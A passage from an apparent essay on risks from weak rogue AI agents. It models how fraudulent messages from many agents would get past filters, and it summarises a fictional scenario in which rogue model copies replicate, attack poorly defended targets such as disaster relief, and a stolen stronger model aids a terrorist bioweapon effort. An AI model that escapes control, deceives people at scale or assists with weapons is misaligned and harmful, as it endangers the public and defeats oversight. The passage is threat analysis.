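Finally, rogue agents can use fraud, which doesn't depend on software flaws. Patching a flaw closes it for good, but blocking one fraudulent message doesn't stop the next, so fraud resembles the missile case more than the border case. If 60,000 rogue agents each send one deceptive message a day and filters stop 99% of them, 600 get through. If each agent sends 100 messages, 60,000 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that trick people for later work, but if these attacks follow the missile pattern, large numbers of weak agents could stay useful for fraud long after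 software flaws have become scarce.

### Early rogue copies in a published scenario

In the Rogue Replication Timeline, an offshoot of *AI 2027*, the early rogue copies survive and do damage but never come close to prevailing. The first wave starts in mid-2026, when a capable enough model becomes open-weight. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others release it on purpose, often with some cryptocurrency to get started. Removing every copy would mean shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so governments and the leading AI companies go after the most harmful copies first.

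The few copies with destructive goals are about as good at hacking as human professionals, and most of their attacks fail. They choose targets that human attackers usually leave alone, such as disaster relief, because these are less well defended. Poorer countries suffer most. The copies can improve themselves only by retraining an existing model slightly or giving it better tools, so they remain well behind the leading companies' models.

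This is fiction, and its count of about 100,000 rogue copies by November 2026 was too high. But it is one of the few detailed attempts to work out what weak rogue agents would do, and it starts from the same premise as this comparison, that the defenders have better models.

In the story, the danger rises sharply when the rogue agents get a better model. In early 2027, the American government deploys a much stronger model, Agent-2, to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Someone at a cloud company copies its parameters and sells access to it, and within about a month it replaces most of the older rogue copies. The hundred thousand weaker copies could not meaningfully help terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but a terrorist group now starts developing a biological weapon with a small cluster of Agent-2 copies.
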